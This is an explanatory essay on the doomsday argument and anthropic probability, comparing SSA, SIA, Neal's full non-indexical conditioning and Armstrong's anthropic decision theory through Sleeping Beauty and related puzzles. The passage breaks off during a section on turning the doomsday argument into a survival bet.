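# The Doomsday Argument Without a Reference Class: Full Non-Indexical Conditioning and Anthropic Decision Theory

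## The doomsday argument and the choice of reference class

The doomsday argument is a probabilistic argument that humanity will probably die out sooner than we would expect from ordinary evidence, such as how often large asteroids hit the Earth and how likely a nuclear war is. The argument adds to this evidence your birth rank, which is your position in the order in which all humans are born. Your birth rank is about 60 billionth. That would be unusually early if humanity went on to settle the galaxy and hundreds of trillions of people followed, but ordinary if humanity ended within a few centuries, so it counts as evidence that the end is near.

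According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* (2002), in his book *Anthropic Bias*, the astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument first but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie set it out in print in 1989. The physicist Richard Gott published a version in 1993, but his calculation leaves out whatever you already know about the risks. As Bostrom points out, it would give the same forecast for Stonehenge to a tourist and to a terrorist with a truck full of explosives. Leslie's version, which is the relevant one here, can take such knowledge into account.

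### From birth rank to extinction

Write N for the total number of humans who will ever live, and r for your own birth rank. Now reason as if you were a random draw from all N humans. If n people ever live, you were equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n, so

P(R = r | N = n) = 1/n when n ≥ r, and 0 when n < r.

You also have a prior, P(N = n), which is how likely you thought each total before you took your rank into account. Bayes' rule combines the two. Multiply the prior for each total by 1/n, then rescale so that everything adds up to one:

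P(N = n | R = r) = [P(N = n)/n] ÷ Σ [P(N = m)/m], for n ≥ r, where the sum runs over every m ≥ r.

All the pessimism comes from that division by n.

The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives a convenient example. Suppose we will either destroy ourselves soon, for a total of 10¹¹ humans, or spread through the galaxy, for a total of 10¹⁴, and you think these equally likely. Your rank is 6 × 10¹⁰, which fits both. The probability of the larger future is now

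(0.5/10¹⁴) ÷ (0.5/10¹¹ + 0.5/10¹⁴) = 1/1001 ≈ 0.000999.

The odds have gone from even to a thousand to one against. If you had conditioned only on at least 60 billion people having lived, the probability would have stayed at 0.5. The whole difference comes from indexical information, which is about which observer you are, or where and when you are, rather than what the world contains.

The doomsday argument can make a short future probable even for someone who starts out optimistic. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, starts with a 5% chance that only 200 billion people will ever live and a 95% chance of 200 trillion, and ends up 98% confident of the smaller number. But the result depends on the prior. Someone who began with odds of a million to one in favor of the long future would still favor it by a thousand to one.

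(It is tempting to object that every particular rank was improbable, so yours can't prove anything. Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, agrees about the improbability and denies that it matters. What moves the odds is that your rank is a thousand times more improbable on one hypothesis than on the other.)

### Why a random draw?

The 1/n rests on a rule of reasoning that Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption (SSA): reason as if you were a random draw from the observers who actually exist in your reference class. The draw is imaginary, and the reference class is the set of observers it is made from. For now, let that set be all humans.

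The case for SSA starts from situations where it seems plainly right. In the Dungeon thought experiment, a hundred prisoners sit in separate cells, ninety with blue outer walls and ten with red. You are a prisoner who can't see the outside of your own cell. Surely you should be 90% confident that its outer wall is blue. If all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety of them win, whether they were assigned their cells by lot or have been there since birth.

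Leslie's emerald example, which Bostrom takes up in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, applies the same reasoning to people living at different times. Three people receive emeralds in one century, and five thousand others receive them several centuries later. You have an emerald and don't know which century you are in. The sensible bet is the later century, because if everyone bets that way, five thousand people win and three lose.

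Unlike the previous two examples, Incubator varies the number of people, as the doomsday argument does. A machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates another person in each of cells 2 to 100; otherwise it stops. You find yourself in a cell without knowing its number, and you give heads a probability of 1/2. Then you step outside and see that you were in cell 1. This was certain given tails but had a probability of only 1/100 given heads, so by Bayes' rule the probability of heads falls from 1/2 to 1/101. With birth ranks in place of cell numbers, this looks just like the doomsday argument.

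In Incubator, however, you spend some time not knowing your cell number, and you can ask what you believed then. Nobody has ever known all about asteroids and population growth while having no idea whether they were the tenth human or the ten-trillionth. In 1996 Bostrom thought that this hardly mattered, because you could imagine yourself in an isolation chamber with amnesia and work out what you ought to have believed there. By 2002 he was less sure. In his chapter, he tries to construct a suitable state of ignorance by supposing that there are a million alien species, so that you don't know your rank among all observers. The attempt fails, since you would still know your rank among humans. Bostrom leaves the problem unresolved, as an objection that a sceptic may still raise.

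SSA has a second source of support in cosmology, which is harder to dismiss. In a big enough universe, somebody makes every possible observation, including badly mistaken ones. The fact that someone has measured a certain value for a physical constant then fits every theory equally well, so it can't be evidence for any of them. Bostrom argues that SSA lets us ask what fraction of observers would see what we see if a given theory were true, and prefer theories on which that fraction is large. Anyone who rejects SSA needs another account of how measurements can support one theory over another in such a universe.

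SSA leads to conclusions that hardly anyone can believe. Suppose Adam and Eve, the only humans so far, know that if Eve conceives they will have billions of descendants. In that case they would be extremely early humans. So, by the same reasoning as the doomsday argument but with more extreme numbers, SSA with all humans in the reference class implies that the chance that Eve conceives is less than one in a billion, whatever they know about reproduction.

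### Who is in the class?

SSA gives no answer until someone specifies the reference class. *Homo sapiens* is the obvious choice, but Neal asks where exactly that species begins and whether the class should also include extinct species of *Homo*. If chimpanzees and gorillas would belong in the class provided they were clever enough, then under SSA our chances of colonising the galaxy depend partly on research into whether apes can learn language. It is also unclear which of our descendants belong. Suppose they will settle other stars only after putting computers in their brains, and suppose people with such computers fall outside the class. Then the trillions of colonists would not be counted, and the argument may not count against galactic colonisation at all.

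In one of Neal's examples, the reference class stays the same, but archaeologists discover that an extra 10¹¹ people lived in ancient China between 15000 and 5000 years ago. Your birth rank rises from 6 × 10¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10¹¹. The two totals you consider equally likely are now 2 × 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴, and the odds on the larger one rise from 1/1000 to 1/500. The discovery has doubled the odds of a long future, even though your picture of the future hasn't changed. In the scenario with the smaller total, 4 × 10¹⁰ people are still to come, just as before the discovery.

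A committed doomsayer could accept this. If you are a random draw, how early you are depends on how many people came before you, and we have learned that more did. But the odds double in the same way if we discover nothing and only change the definition of "people" to include 10¹¹ earlier hominins.

Changing the reference class can even reverse the conclusion. Neal suggests that the class might consist of intellectual communities rather than individuals, since it is communities that discuss arguments like this one. Modern communications have left the world with a single such community. If civilisation collapsed without killing everybody, there would be many again, whereas a civilisation able to colonise the galaxy would probably stay in contact and remain a single community. Fewer communities would lie ahead after colonisation than after collapse, so doomsday reasoning would favour colonisation.

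Leslie held that you may choose the reference class to suit your question, so if you want to know about the prospects of two-armed humans, you can count only two-armed humans. He and Carter even allowed the class of humans born in the same week as you or later, in which you are bound to be exceptionally early. They thought this was harmless because the prior probability that humanity would end that week was tiny. Bostrom convincingly replies that the evidence about that week is the same whichever class you use, but the size of the doomsday shift varies with the class. A low prior could therefore offset the shift for at most one class.

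Bostrom gives a more careful answer in *Observation Selection Theory*, where he samples from brief stretches of an observer's life ("observer-moments") instead of whole observers. He argues that the reference class can't contain only moments that feel exactly like yours, or the trouble with cosmology comes back. It also can't contain every moment of every observer, or Adam and Eve could conclude that Eve almost certainly won't get pregnant. Between these limits he expects the choice to remain partly subjective. This doesn't alarm him, because Bayesians already accept that reasonable people can start from different priors, and they might reasonably differ over the reference class too.

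The comparison is the best defence of the reference class, but it does little to support the doomsday argument. To get the full probability shift, you must include far-future people in your reference class, however much their concerns and brains differ from yours. Bostrom concludes in *Observation Selection Theory Applied* that nobody is rationally required to do that. The argument keeps more of its force if the future people would be very much like us.

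Neal rejects the comparison because a prior expresses beliefs about the world, such as how often species with advanced technology destroy themselves, and a choice of reference class does not. At most, the choice reflects an ethical judgement about who counts as human, which is no reason to change your mind about whether anyone will colonise the galaxy. Bostrom would say that the choice belongs with your opinions about which observer you are. But in Neal's example you already know which observer you are, and the choice still changes the answer to a factual question by a factor of up to a thousand, so Neal seems to be right on this point. Reference classes also cause trouble outside the doomsday argument. *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) describes a "widely shared worry" that nobody can make the class clear, and Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference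 Classes* doubts that "a set of observers" is well defined.

### Cancelling the shift

There is a way to keep the random draw and lose the doom. SSA draws you from the people who actually exist, however many that turns out to be. Suppose you treat yourself instead as a random draw from all *possible* observers, including those in worlds that may not be real. This is the self-indication assumption (SIA). Each possible observer carries the probability of their world, and a world of n people contains n of them. So before you consider your rank, the prior for that world gets multiplied by n:

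P(N = n) becomes n P(N = n) ÷ Σ m P(N = m).

Now bring in the rank. Its likelihood is 1/n as before, and n × 1/n = 1. What remains, for n ≥ r, is

P(N = n | R = r) = P(N = n) ÷ Σ P(N = m), summed over m ≥ r,

which is the original prior with the impossibly small totals struck out. In the example, SIA first raises the larger future from 1/2 to 1000/1001, and your birth rank then brings it back down to 1/2. Bostrom credits Dennis Dieks with noticing the cancellation in 1992 and Kopf and colleagues with showing in 1994 that it is exact. Olum, in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, defends it as the correct treatment.

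SIA also removes the dependence on the reference class. Let |C| be the number of observers in your class and |D| the number who have observed exactly what you have. Under SSA, the likelihood of your observations is |D|/|C|. Under SIA, you also multiply by |C|, which leaves |D|. Any class gives the same result if it includes everyone who could have observed what you observe, so it doesn't matter whether people in ancient China are included. Neal takes this as a hint that the reference class was never a good way to describe the reasoning, even where the answer is right. Bostrom rejects SIA because he thinks it favours populous worlds far too strongly.

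Two of the main authors use "SIA" for different things. Neal follows Bostrom and uses it only for the multiplication by n, so he calls the complete rule "SSA+SIA" and SSA on its own "SSA−SIA". Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, uses "SIA" for the complete rule, multiplication and sampling together. From here on, "SIA" has Armstrong's meaning, and "SSA" means self-sampling without any extra weight for populous worlds.

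### Sleeping Beauty

Most of the arguments about SSA and SIA also arise in a much smaller puzzle, Sleeping Beauty, which both methods that try to do without a reference class have to address. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, without telling her the day, and later put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, that is her only awakening. If it landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads?

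"Halfers" answer 1/2 because the coin is fair and Beauty knew she would wake up either way, so she has learned nothing. "Thirders" answer 1/3 because she might be in any of three awakenings that she can't tell apart, and only one of them occurs if the coin lands heads. SIA gives 1/3, and SSA gives 1/2 if the reference class contains only her awakenings in the experiment. Here too, SSA's answer depends on the class. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, it becomes 2/5 when the class also includes Beauty's waking moments outside those awakenings, and it approaches 1/3 as many outsiders are added.

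Suppose someone now tells her that it is Monday. If she is a thirder, her credence in heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If she is a halfer, it rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so she favours heads on a fair coin simply because she has found herself at the first awakening. The halfer's inference is a small-scale version of the doomsday argument.

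## Neal's method of conditioning on everything you remember

SIA undoes the doomsday argument by adding a second adjustment that cancels the first. Neal would rather make neither. His rule, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), is to update on the fact that someone with all your memories exists, and on nothing about which observer you are. For any hypothesis H about the world, you multiply

P(H) × P(someone with your memories exists | H)

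and then rescale so that the results for all the hypotheses add up to one.

"Full" refers to the ordinary principle of using all your evidence when you assign probabilities. When you forecast tomorrow's weather, you look at the barometer and ignore the name of your kindergarten teacher, but only to save effort. Including the name would not change the forecast, because it is equally probable whether or not it rains. In puzzles about observers it is much harder to tell which details are irrelevant, so Neal includes all of them. "Non-indexical", the more contentious part, means leaving out the further fact that these memories are *yours*. In everyday life this omission makes no difference, since nobody else has the same memories.

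Nobody could calculate the probability that a person with exactly your memories exists, but only the ratio of this probability between hypotheses matters. Splitting your memories in two also helps. Your scientific knowledge, which you share with many people, goes into the prior, and you then condition on the personal details that make you unique.

### Twenty subjects and a coin

Suppose an experimenter recruits you and perhaps some other people. You think every number of subjects from 1 to 20 is equally likely. Each subject goes alone into a room, flips a fair coin three times and writes down the result. You write HTT. What should you believe about the number of subjects?

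You might condition on someone having recorded HTT. Each subject has a 7/8 chance of recording something else, so the chance that at least one of n subjects records HTT is 1 − (7/8)ⁿ. After rescaling, the probability that there is only one subject is 0.0093, and the probability that there are twenty is 0.0690.

This looks wrong for two reasons. You were bound to write down some sequence, so it shouldn't matter which one it was. Your recruitment should also matter more than it does here, because experimenters who want twenty subjects are twenty times as likely to pick you as experimenters who want one. If you reason from the indexical fact that they picked *you*, the probability of n subjects is n/210, where 210 is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 20. This probability ranges from 0.0048 for one subject to 0.0952 for twenty.

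FNC gives the same answer without the indexical fact. You know that a subject recorded HTT, and also that this subject has your hair colour, went to your school and shares your opinion of rice pudding. Let ε be the minute chance that any given subject fits the whole description. The chance that a given subject fits it and also records HTT is ε/8, so the chance that at least one of n subjects does is

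1 − (1 − ε/8)ⁿ ≈ nε/8.

The ε/8 is the same for every n, so it drops out when you rescale, and n/210 remains.

The rare details matter because HTT alone is so common. With ten subjects, the chance that somebody records it is already 74%. Ten more subjects raise this only to 93%, since they will mostly repeat a result that somebody already has. So twenty subjects make the evidence only 7.4 times as probable as one subject does. As the description gets rarer, two subjects are less likely to both match it, so each extra subject adds nearly as much to the probability of a match as the first did. With ten flips each instead of three, the ratio would already be 19.8. The first calculation went wrong because it left out most of the evidence, and including that evidence corrects it without using the word "you".

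This example is easier for Neal's method than the doomsday argument, though, which is about people who may never exist. Here the potential subjects exist whether or not anyone recruits them, so a defender of SSA can also get n/210 by putting all of them in the reference class.

### The doomsday calculation

Now let the hypotheses be the possible totals of humans who will ever live. Your memories include your birth rank, r. Write δ for the tiny probability that someone exists with that rank and all the rest of your memories, given that at least r people live. Then

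P(someone with your memories exists | N = n) = δ when n ≥ r, and 0 when n < r.

Bayes' rule gives, for n ≥ r,

P(N = n | your memories) = δ P(N = n) ÷ Σ δ P(N = m) = P(N = n) ÷ Σ P(N = m), summed over m ≥ r.

This is the prior with the impossible totals removed. In the example with totals of 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴, the probability of the larger future is 0.5δ ÷ (0.5δ + 0.5δ) = 0.5, compared with about 0.001 under SSA. SIA also gives 0.5, but Neal's method reaches it without having to cancel a factor of n.

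Extra people mattered a lot in the coin experiment because each extra subject made it more likely that somebody would fit your description. They make no difference here, since people born after the colonisation of the galaxy will remember a different century and so can't fit it.

The argument assumes that δ is the same for every total of at least r, meaning that a longer future doesn't alter the chance of a person like you at rank r. This seems fairly safe, since nothing that happens after your birth can change whether it happened. But the assumption could fail if the length of our future and the course of our past had a common cause. For example, reckless species might have more violent early histories and also die out sooner. Your memories of history would then be evidence about how long humanity will last, but evidence of the usual kind, which a historian could use without considering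 birth ranks.

A footnote in Neal's paper contains a stranger exception to the assumption, which is that we might be living in a computer simulation. If a galactic civilisation would run simulations of its own past, a long future could provide extra chances for someone to have your memories, including a false memory of being about the 60 billionth human. If such a person were ten times as likely to exist given a long future, FNC would raise the probability of that future from 0.5 to 10/11.

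The same reasoning applies to ranks that have nothing to do with time. Neal imagines a village of about a hundred people in the Himalayas, the highest permanent settlement in the world. You live there, and from what a few visitors have managed to convey, you think the world's population is equally likely to be a few million or a few billion. Under SSA with all humans in the reference class, your place among the hundred highest people should make you favour the few million by a factor of about a thousand. This is absurd, and FNC avoids it because someone with your memories of the village is equally likely to exist however many people live in the lowlands.

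Some versions of the doomsday argument include other intelligent species. You then know your rank among humans but not among all observers. If you know how the total populations of species vary, SSA produces no doomsday shift, because you were more likely to be in a populous species to begin with, and this offsets the lower chance of having such a low rank within it. SSA does produce the shift if you are unsure how long species *typically* last, for example because advanced technology might either destroy most of them early or protect them. Your low rank is then evidence that most species die out early, presumably including yours.

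FNC favors theories on which more species reach r individuals, because each such species is another chance for someone with your memories to exist. What happens to a species after that doesn't affect a theory's probability. A theory therefore loses probability if it predicts that most species die before reaching our stage, but not if it predicts that they die just after.

### Why the answers match SIA

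If a hypothesis implies |C| observers who might have had your memories, each with a chance ε of having them, SIA multiplies its prior by |C| and the random draw multiplies it by ε. The combined factor, ε|C|, is the *expected number* of people with your memories. FNC instead multiplies the prior by the *probability that there is at least one*. When the expected number is far below one, the two factors are almost equal, because two or more such people would be much less likely than exactly one. They differ noticeably only in a universe so large that duplicates of you become likely.

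*Anthropics*, a post about FNC, gives a cleaner example, in which identical copies of you each watch and remember a series of independent random bits. The more bits they remember, the closer FNC gets to SIA, and the two are the same in the limit of infinitely many bits.

Even where the answers agree, SIA can take a peculiar route. There are about 10²¹ times as many bacteria on Earth as humans. Under SIA, the theory that bacteria are intelligent first gains a factor of 10²¹, because it implies so many more observers, and then loses the same factor when you notice that you are not a bacterium. Under FNC nothing happens at all, because the inner life of bacteria has no effect on whether someone with your memories exists. (Under SSA, if intelligent bacteria would belong to the reference class, the theory suffers only the loss. You could practically rule out intelligent bacteria without a microscope.)

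### Beauty and the Prince

FNC matches SIA, so it makes Sleeping Beauty a thirder. No two awakenings would feel identical to her. A fly might crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday, and her heart rate would differ a little. If the chance of her having exactly her present experience on a given day is ε, then the chance of her having it at some point is ε if the coin landed heads and very nearly 2ε if it landed tails. So the probability of heads is 1/3. On this view, she learns on waking that someone had precisely this experience, so the halfer is wrong to claim that she learns nothing.

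Halfers will want a reason to accept the rule that leads there, and Neal offers a test that uses imaginary companions. If you and an intelligent friend have the same information but reach different conclusions about the facts, at least one of you has reasoned incorrectly. Neal therefore gives Beauty a companion, the Prince, who sleeps in the same room. The experimenters wake him on both days however the coin lands, and they erase his memory of Monday before waking him on Tuesday.

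Suppose the Prince wakes and sees that Beauty is awake too. If the coin landed heads, the chance of this was only 1/2, since today might have been Tuesday, when she would be asleep. If it landed tails, the chance was 1. So he gives heads a probability of 1/3, and few people would dispute that. If he tells Beauty, she will agree that his reasoning is right for him, and since she has the same information, it seems hard for her to keep believing 1/2. She doesn't even need to hear it from him, because she can work out what he must think. She could do this if he were hidden behind a curtain, and he may not need to be there at all.

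If Beauty and the Prince both use SSA and each counts only their own awakenings, they disagree. They can agree by sharing a reference class, but then their answer again depends on who else is in it. The answer is 2/5 if the class contains only Beauty's and the Prince's awakenings, and about 1/3 if it contains every human awakening. Under FNC they agree automatically, because FNC uses only non-indexical information and they share all of it.

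This is strong evidence against combining SSA with a narrow reference class, but a halfer can reply that Beauty and the Prince perhaps don't have quite the same evidence. The Prince learns something when he sees that Beauty is awake, because he could have woken to find her asleep, whereas Beauty could not have woken to find herself asleep.

Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, attacks this point by letting Beauty dream. (Lewisian halfers follow the philosopher David Lewis in answering 1/2.) While she dreams, her credence in heads is 1/2. When someone wakes her, she learns that she has been woken today, and her credence falls below 1/2 by principles that Lewisian halfers already accept. To get exactly 1/3, Ackermans needs two more assumptions about what Beauty believes in her dreams.

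### The Sailor's Child

Memory-erasing drugs may make it harder to reason about the problem, so Neal offers one without them. A sailor regularly visits two ports, and in each lives a woman who wants a child by him. He tosses a coin and will have a child with each of them if it lands tails. If it lands heads, he will have a child only with the woman whose city comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, a book he owns but has not yet opened. You are his child. You know all this, but you have never seen the book, and neither you nor your mother knows whether he had a child with the other woman. How likely is it that you are his only child?

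If the coin landed tails, your mother was certain to have a child by him. If it landed heads, the chance was 1/2, since as far as you know, either city might come first. So the probability of heads is 1/3, and you probably have a half-sibling. If you find it confusing that you might have been the other child, you can ask your mother, who will also answer 1/3. She plays the same role as the Prince. If you later find a copy of the book and see that your city comes first, you learn that your birth was certain either way, and the probability of heads returns to 1/2. This corresponds to someone telling Beauty that it is Monday.

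Rosenthal's *A mathematical analysis of the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2008) describes a similar case with twins in separate rooms. The experimenters wake both twins if a coin lands tails and one at random if it lands heads, so each twin who wakes should give heads a probability of 1/3. But Rosenthal admits that the step from the twins to Beauty is not completely secure, because two people who each wake once may not be equivalent to one person who wakes twice. The Sailor's Child differs from Sleeping Beauty in the same way. Neal thinks this difference doesn't matter, because the Beauties of Monday and Tuesday are like two children of the Beauty who fell asleep on Sunday, only more alike than real siblings.

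Rosenthal tries to close the gap by adding a hidden dime. If the coin lands tails, the dime lies heads up during Monday's interview and tails up during Tuesday's. If the coin lands heads, the experimenters flip the dime once before the only interview. If Beauty could see the dime heads up, she would know that an interview had taken place with the dime heads up. That was certain if the coin landed tails and had a probability of 1/2 if it landed heads, so she would answer 1/3. She would also answer 1/3 if she saw the dime tails up, so she should answer 1/3 without looking.

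The dime serves the same purpose as the fly on the wall, but with one bit of detail instead of millions. It also makes a critic's objection easier to see.

### Is there still a hidden draw?

Seeing the dime heads up could teach Beauty that *some* interview took place with it heads up, or that *this* one did. The first is twice as probable if the coin landed tails as if it landed heads. According to a halfer, the second has a probability of 1/2 whether the coin landed heads or tails, and so gives her no evidence about the coin, because after tails this interview is equally likely to be Monday's or Tuesday's.

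The online writer dadadarren (2022), in *The First-Person Perspective Is Not A Random Sample*, rejects the idea that being this particular person is the outcome of a draw. FNC seems consistent with this view because it doesn't require anyone to imagine a draw, but it arguably assumes one implicitly.

Suppose a couple has two children. You ask them to send a boy if they have one, and a boy arrives. The probability that both children are boys is 1/3. He mentions that he was born on a Wednesday, which doesn't change the probability. If you had instead asked for a boy born on a Wednesday, and one had arrived, the probability of two boys would be 13/27, because a couple with two boys is nearly twice as likely as a couple with one to have a boy born on a Wednesday. You learn in both cases that the couple has a boy born on a Wednesday, but the probabilities differ because you learned it in different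 ways.

Beauty just opened her eyes and saw the fly. Yet under FNC she calculates as if she had asked in advance for an awakening with exactly that fly in it and somebody had found one. The critic concludes that FNC relies on an unstated selection process after all.

The example of the two children does not count against FNC, which conditions on *everything* you remember, including what you asked. If you asked for any boy, the chance that one arrives and says he was born on a Wednesday is 1/7 whether the couple has two boys or a boy and a girl, so the probability of two boys stays at 1/3. If you asked for a boy born on a Wednesday, the chances that one arrives are 13/49 and 7/49 respectively, so the probability of two boys is 13/27. The statement that the couple has a boy born on a Wednesday is misleading only because it leaves out most of what you know, just as "someone recorded HTT" did.

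Beauty's case is harder, because she didn't ask anyone a question. The calculation already includes all her experiences, so Neal argues that a critic who wants to get back to 1/2 would have to add something like an "essence", a unique tag that each awakening has in addition to everything she experiences in it, and which she somehow knows. A second awakening would then not give her present state a second chance to occur, because it would have the wrong essence. Neal finds such essences mystical and sees no need for them.

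A critic can object that "this one" is an ordinary thought and that leaving it out is a substantive choice. That seems right, so FNC assumes more than the bare advice to use all your evidence. But the objection doesn't bring back the doomsday argument. To get the 1/n, you must suppose that you were equally likely to be any of the n people who ever live. That is explicitly a random draw, so anyone who rejects all such draws must reject this one too.

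FNC requires only the probability that someone with your memories exists. To compare FNC with SIA, Neal also needs the class of "observers who might have had your memories", which may look like a reference class under another name. But the exact boundary of this class doesn't matter because, as under SIA, adding beings who could never have had your memories, such as chimpanzees, changes nothing.

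You still need some opinion about what could have produced a person like you, such as whether a planet on the far side of the galaxy could have, but this opinion can be very vague. Neal compares this to guessing from photographs whether a house is in India or Canada. An expert on architecture would know, and everyone else has to use probabilities that reflect their own ignorance. Research could reduce our ignorance about planets and biology, but no research will settle whether our descendants belong to a reference class. In the doomsday calculation, all of this vagueness affects only δ, which cancels.

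## Armstrong's method of choosing bets without asking which observer you are

Neal's method gives Beauty a probability of 1/3 for heads, which a halfer can still dispute. Armstrong thinks nobody needs the number they are disputing. In his anthropic decision theory (ADT), you decide which bets to accept without asking how likely you are to be one observer rather than another.

### The same bets from different beliefs

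Suppose that whenever Beauty wakes, someone offers to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she considers only the current purchase, the most she should pay is £1 times her probability of tails, which is £2/3 for a thirder and £1/2 for a halfer. But after tails she gets the offer twice, and since she can't tell the two awakenings apart, she will presumably give the same answer both times. Her maximum price therefore depends on whether she takes the other purchase into account.

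Under causal decision theory you count only what your act brings about, and buying a coupon at one awakening does nothing to make Beauty buy one at the other. Under evidential decision theory you also count whatever your act is evidence for, and buying one now is excellent evidence that she buys one on the other day too. At a price of x, an evidential halfer therefore expects to gain

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

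and a causal thirder expects to gain

⅔ × (1 − x) − ⅓ × x = ⅔ − x.

Both will buy at any price below £2/3. The same sums for the other two pairings give these limits:

| | Causal (counts this purchase only) | Evidential (counts both purchases) |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| Thirder | £2/3 | £4/5 |

So if Beauty will pay at most £2/3, you can't tell whether she thinks tails has a probability of 1/2 or 2/3. This is Armstrong's main reason for dropping the probability.

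The other two pairings lose money. Briggs shows this in the thesis *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (2009), whose chapter on Beauty became the 2010 paper "Putting a Value on Beauty". The argument uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that someone accepts with full knowledge of the terms but that together lose money whatever happens. On Sunday a causal halfer accepts a bet that loses her $15 on heads and wins her $15 on tails. At each awakening she accepts another that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. (A few pennies, left out here, make each bet look slightly better than fair to her.) If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10, and if it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she ends up $5 down either way.

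For the evidential thirder, the Sunday bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and each later bet loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. Each later bet looks fair to her because she counts the $5 win twice: ⅓ × (−20) + ⅔ × 10 = 0. She also loses $5 overall, whichever way the coin lands. Briggs proves that no such set of bets can guarantee a loss for a causal thirder or an evidential halfer, and concludes that the right probability for Beauty depends on the right decision theory.

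That result doesn't hold in every variant of the puzzle. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, constructs a variant in which Beauties who follow evidential decision theory are certain to lose, whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument assumes that Beauty treats her act as evidence about what she would do both when her information is exactly the same and when it is different but "symmetric".

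Causal thirders do better. In 1997 Piccione and Rubinstein showed that when all the decision-makers are exact copies, a causal thirder can always stick to the policy that is best in advance. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer extend this to predictors and imperfect copies, provided their behaviour varies smoothly with yours. They also show that in some cases where that behaviour varies in jumps, no reasonable rule for self-locating beliefs makes this possible.

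But being able to stick to the best policy doesn't guarantee choosing it. In one of their examples, twin bank robbers, Dorothea and Theodora, each decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora has to decide twice, with amnesia in between, and the more likely Dorothea is to stay silent, the more likely Theodora is too. If Dorothea follows causal decision theory, she can settle on the best policy, which is to stay silent about 88% of the time. But she can also settle on always testifying, or on staying silent about 36% of the time, which is the worst policy. Someone who keeps self-locating probabilities still needs a way to choose among these policies, whereas Armstrong starts from the best one.

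### Three principles and a definition

Armstrong's first principle is that when Beauty wakes, she should act as she would have wanted to on Sunday, provided that her aims haven't changed. On Sunday she knows who she is and what day it is, and the coin is fair, so she can work out the best policy by ordinary means.

Some versions of the puzzle have no equivalent of Beauty's Sunday, when a plan could be made in advance. Incubator creates its people from scratch, and nobody planned ahead for the sailor's children. For these cases, the second principle is that background details irrelevant to a decision shouldn't change it. One such detail is whether the people in the cells began as a single person whom the machine copied, so they should act as that person would have wanted. Armstrong supports this by asking what Beauty would pay on waking to recover her memories from before the experiment, just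 long enough to decide. She would presumably pay nothing, since those memories contain nothing relevant to her decision.

The third principle covers selfish people, who may have no common aim even when they are identical. If two situations allow the same combinations of decisions, and each combination leaves each person equally well off in both situations, people should decide the same way in both.

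Those combinations are limited, because two identical Beauties can't give different answers to the same offer. Armstrong calls such a restriction on people's joint decisions a *linking*, and calls it *self-confirming* if believing it makes it true. If two identical people believe they will decide alike, they act on that belief and do decide alike, so this linking is self-confirming. A belief that they will decide differently proves false, because they reason from it in the same way and still decide alike.

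An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same. Given the linking, the agent maximises expected utility using the non-anthropic probabilities of the possible worlds. Linked agents don't need to be identical. Suppose each Beauty has an even chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value the coupon at five pence more. They can still count on making the same decision if the price is below £2/3 or more than five pence above it, because the colour makes no difference at those prices.

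A causal decision theorist may object that the third principle tacitly assumes evidential decision theory. Armstrong replies that even causal agents would want other people, including their own future copies, to follow the principle. They would, but wanting others to cooperate is not a reason to cooperate yourself, and Armstrong admits that causal agents would refuse to. He also leaves open how people who differ should divide the gains from cooperating. Neither gap matters much for the doomsday bet below, because it needs only one bettor.

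Armstrong calls ADT a fragment of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In updateless decision theory, you follow the policy that looks best before you take your own position into account.

### What the coupon is worth

Under ADT, tails has a probability of 1/2 throughout. A total utilitarian Beauty adds up the gains of both awakenings, so buying at price x is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

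and she pays up to £2/3. An average utilitarian Beauty, if she regards her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people, divides the total gain after tails by two. Buying is then worth

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x,

and she pays up to £1/2. One of them bets like a thirder and the other like a halfer, though they agree about the coin and neither has any opinion about what day it is.

The average utilitarian's lower price comes from her values, not from a halfer's probabilities. Her limit is still £1/2 if she is a causal thirder, who gives tails a probability of ⅔ and counts only the effect of her own purchase. That purchase raises the average by only (1 − x)/2 after tails, so it is worth ⅔ × (1 − x)/2 − ⅓ × x = ⅓ − 2x/3, which is zero when x is £1/2.

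*Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (Armstrong 2011) considers selfish Beauties alongside average utilitarian ones, but selfish ones are harder to define. Suppose the experiment creates one of two identical women, chosen at random, after heads and both after tails. If a woman cares only about her own body, she loses nothing when heads produces the other woman. Buying the bet at price x is then worth −x/4 + (1 − x)/2 to her, so she pays up to £2/3. If she cares about whoever has her mind, she loses x whenever the coin lands heads, so she pays up to £1/2. Armstrong takes this as a sign that selfishness is not a stable idea.

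### A bet on survival

It took Armstrong several years to turn the doomsday argument into a bet. In 2011 he thought there was no natural way to do it. Selfish people and average utilitarians can bet as if they believed SSA, but he thought they didn't directly care about human extinction and so wouldn't bet to prevent it. Total utilitarians would care, but they bet as if they believed SIA, which has no doomsday shift. He could get the shift only with contrived agents who were selfish about their own generation but selfless about humanity's survival.

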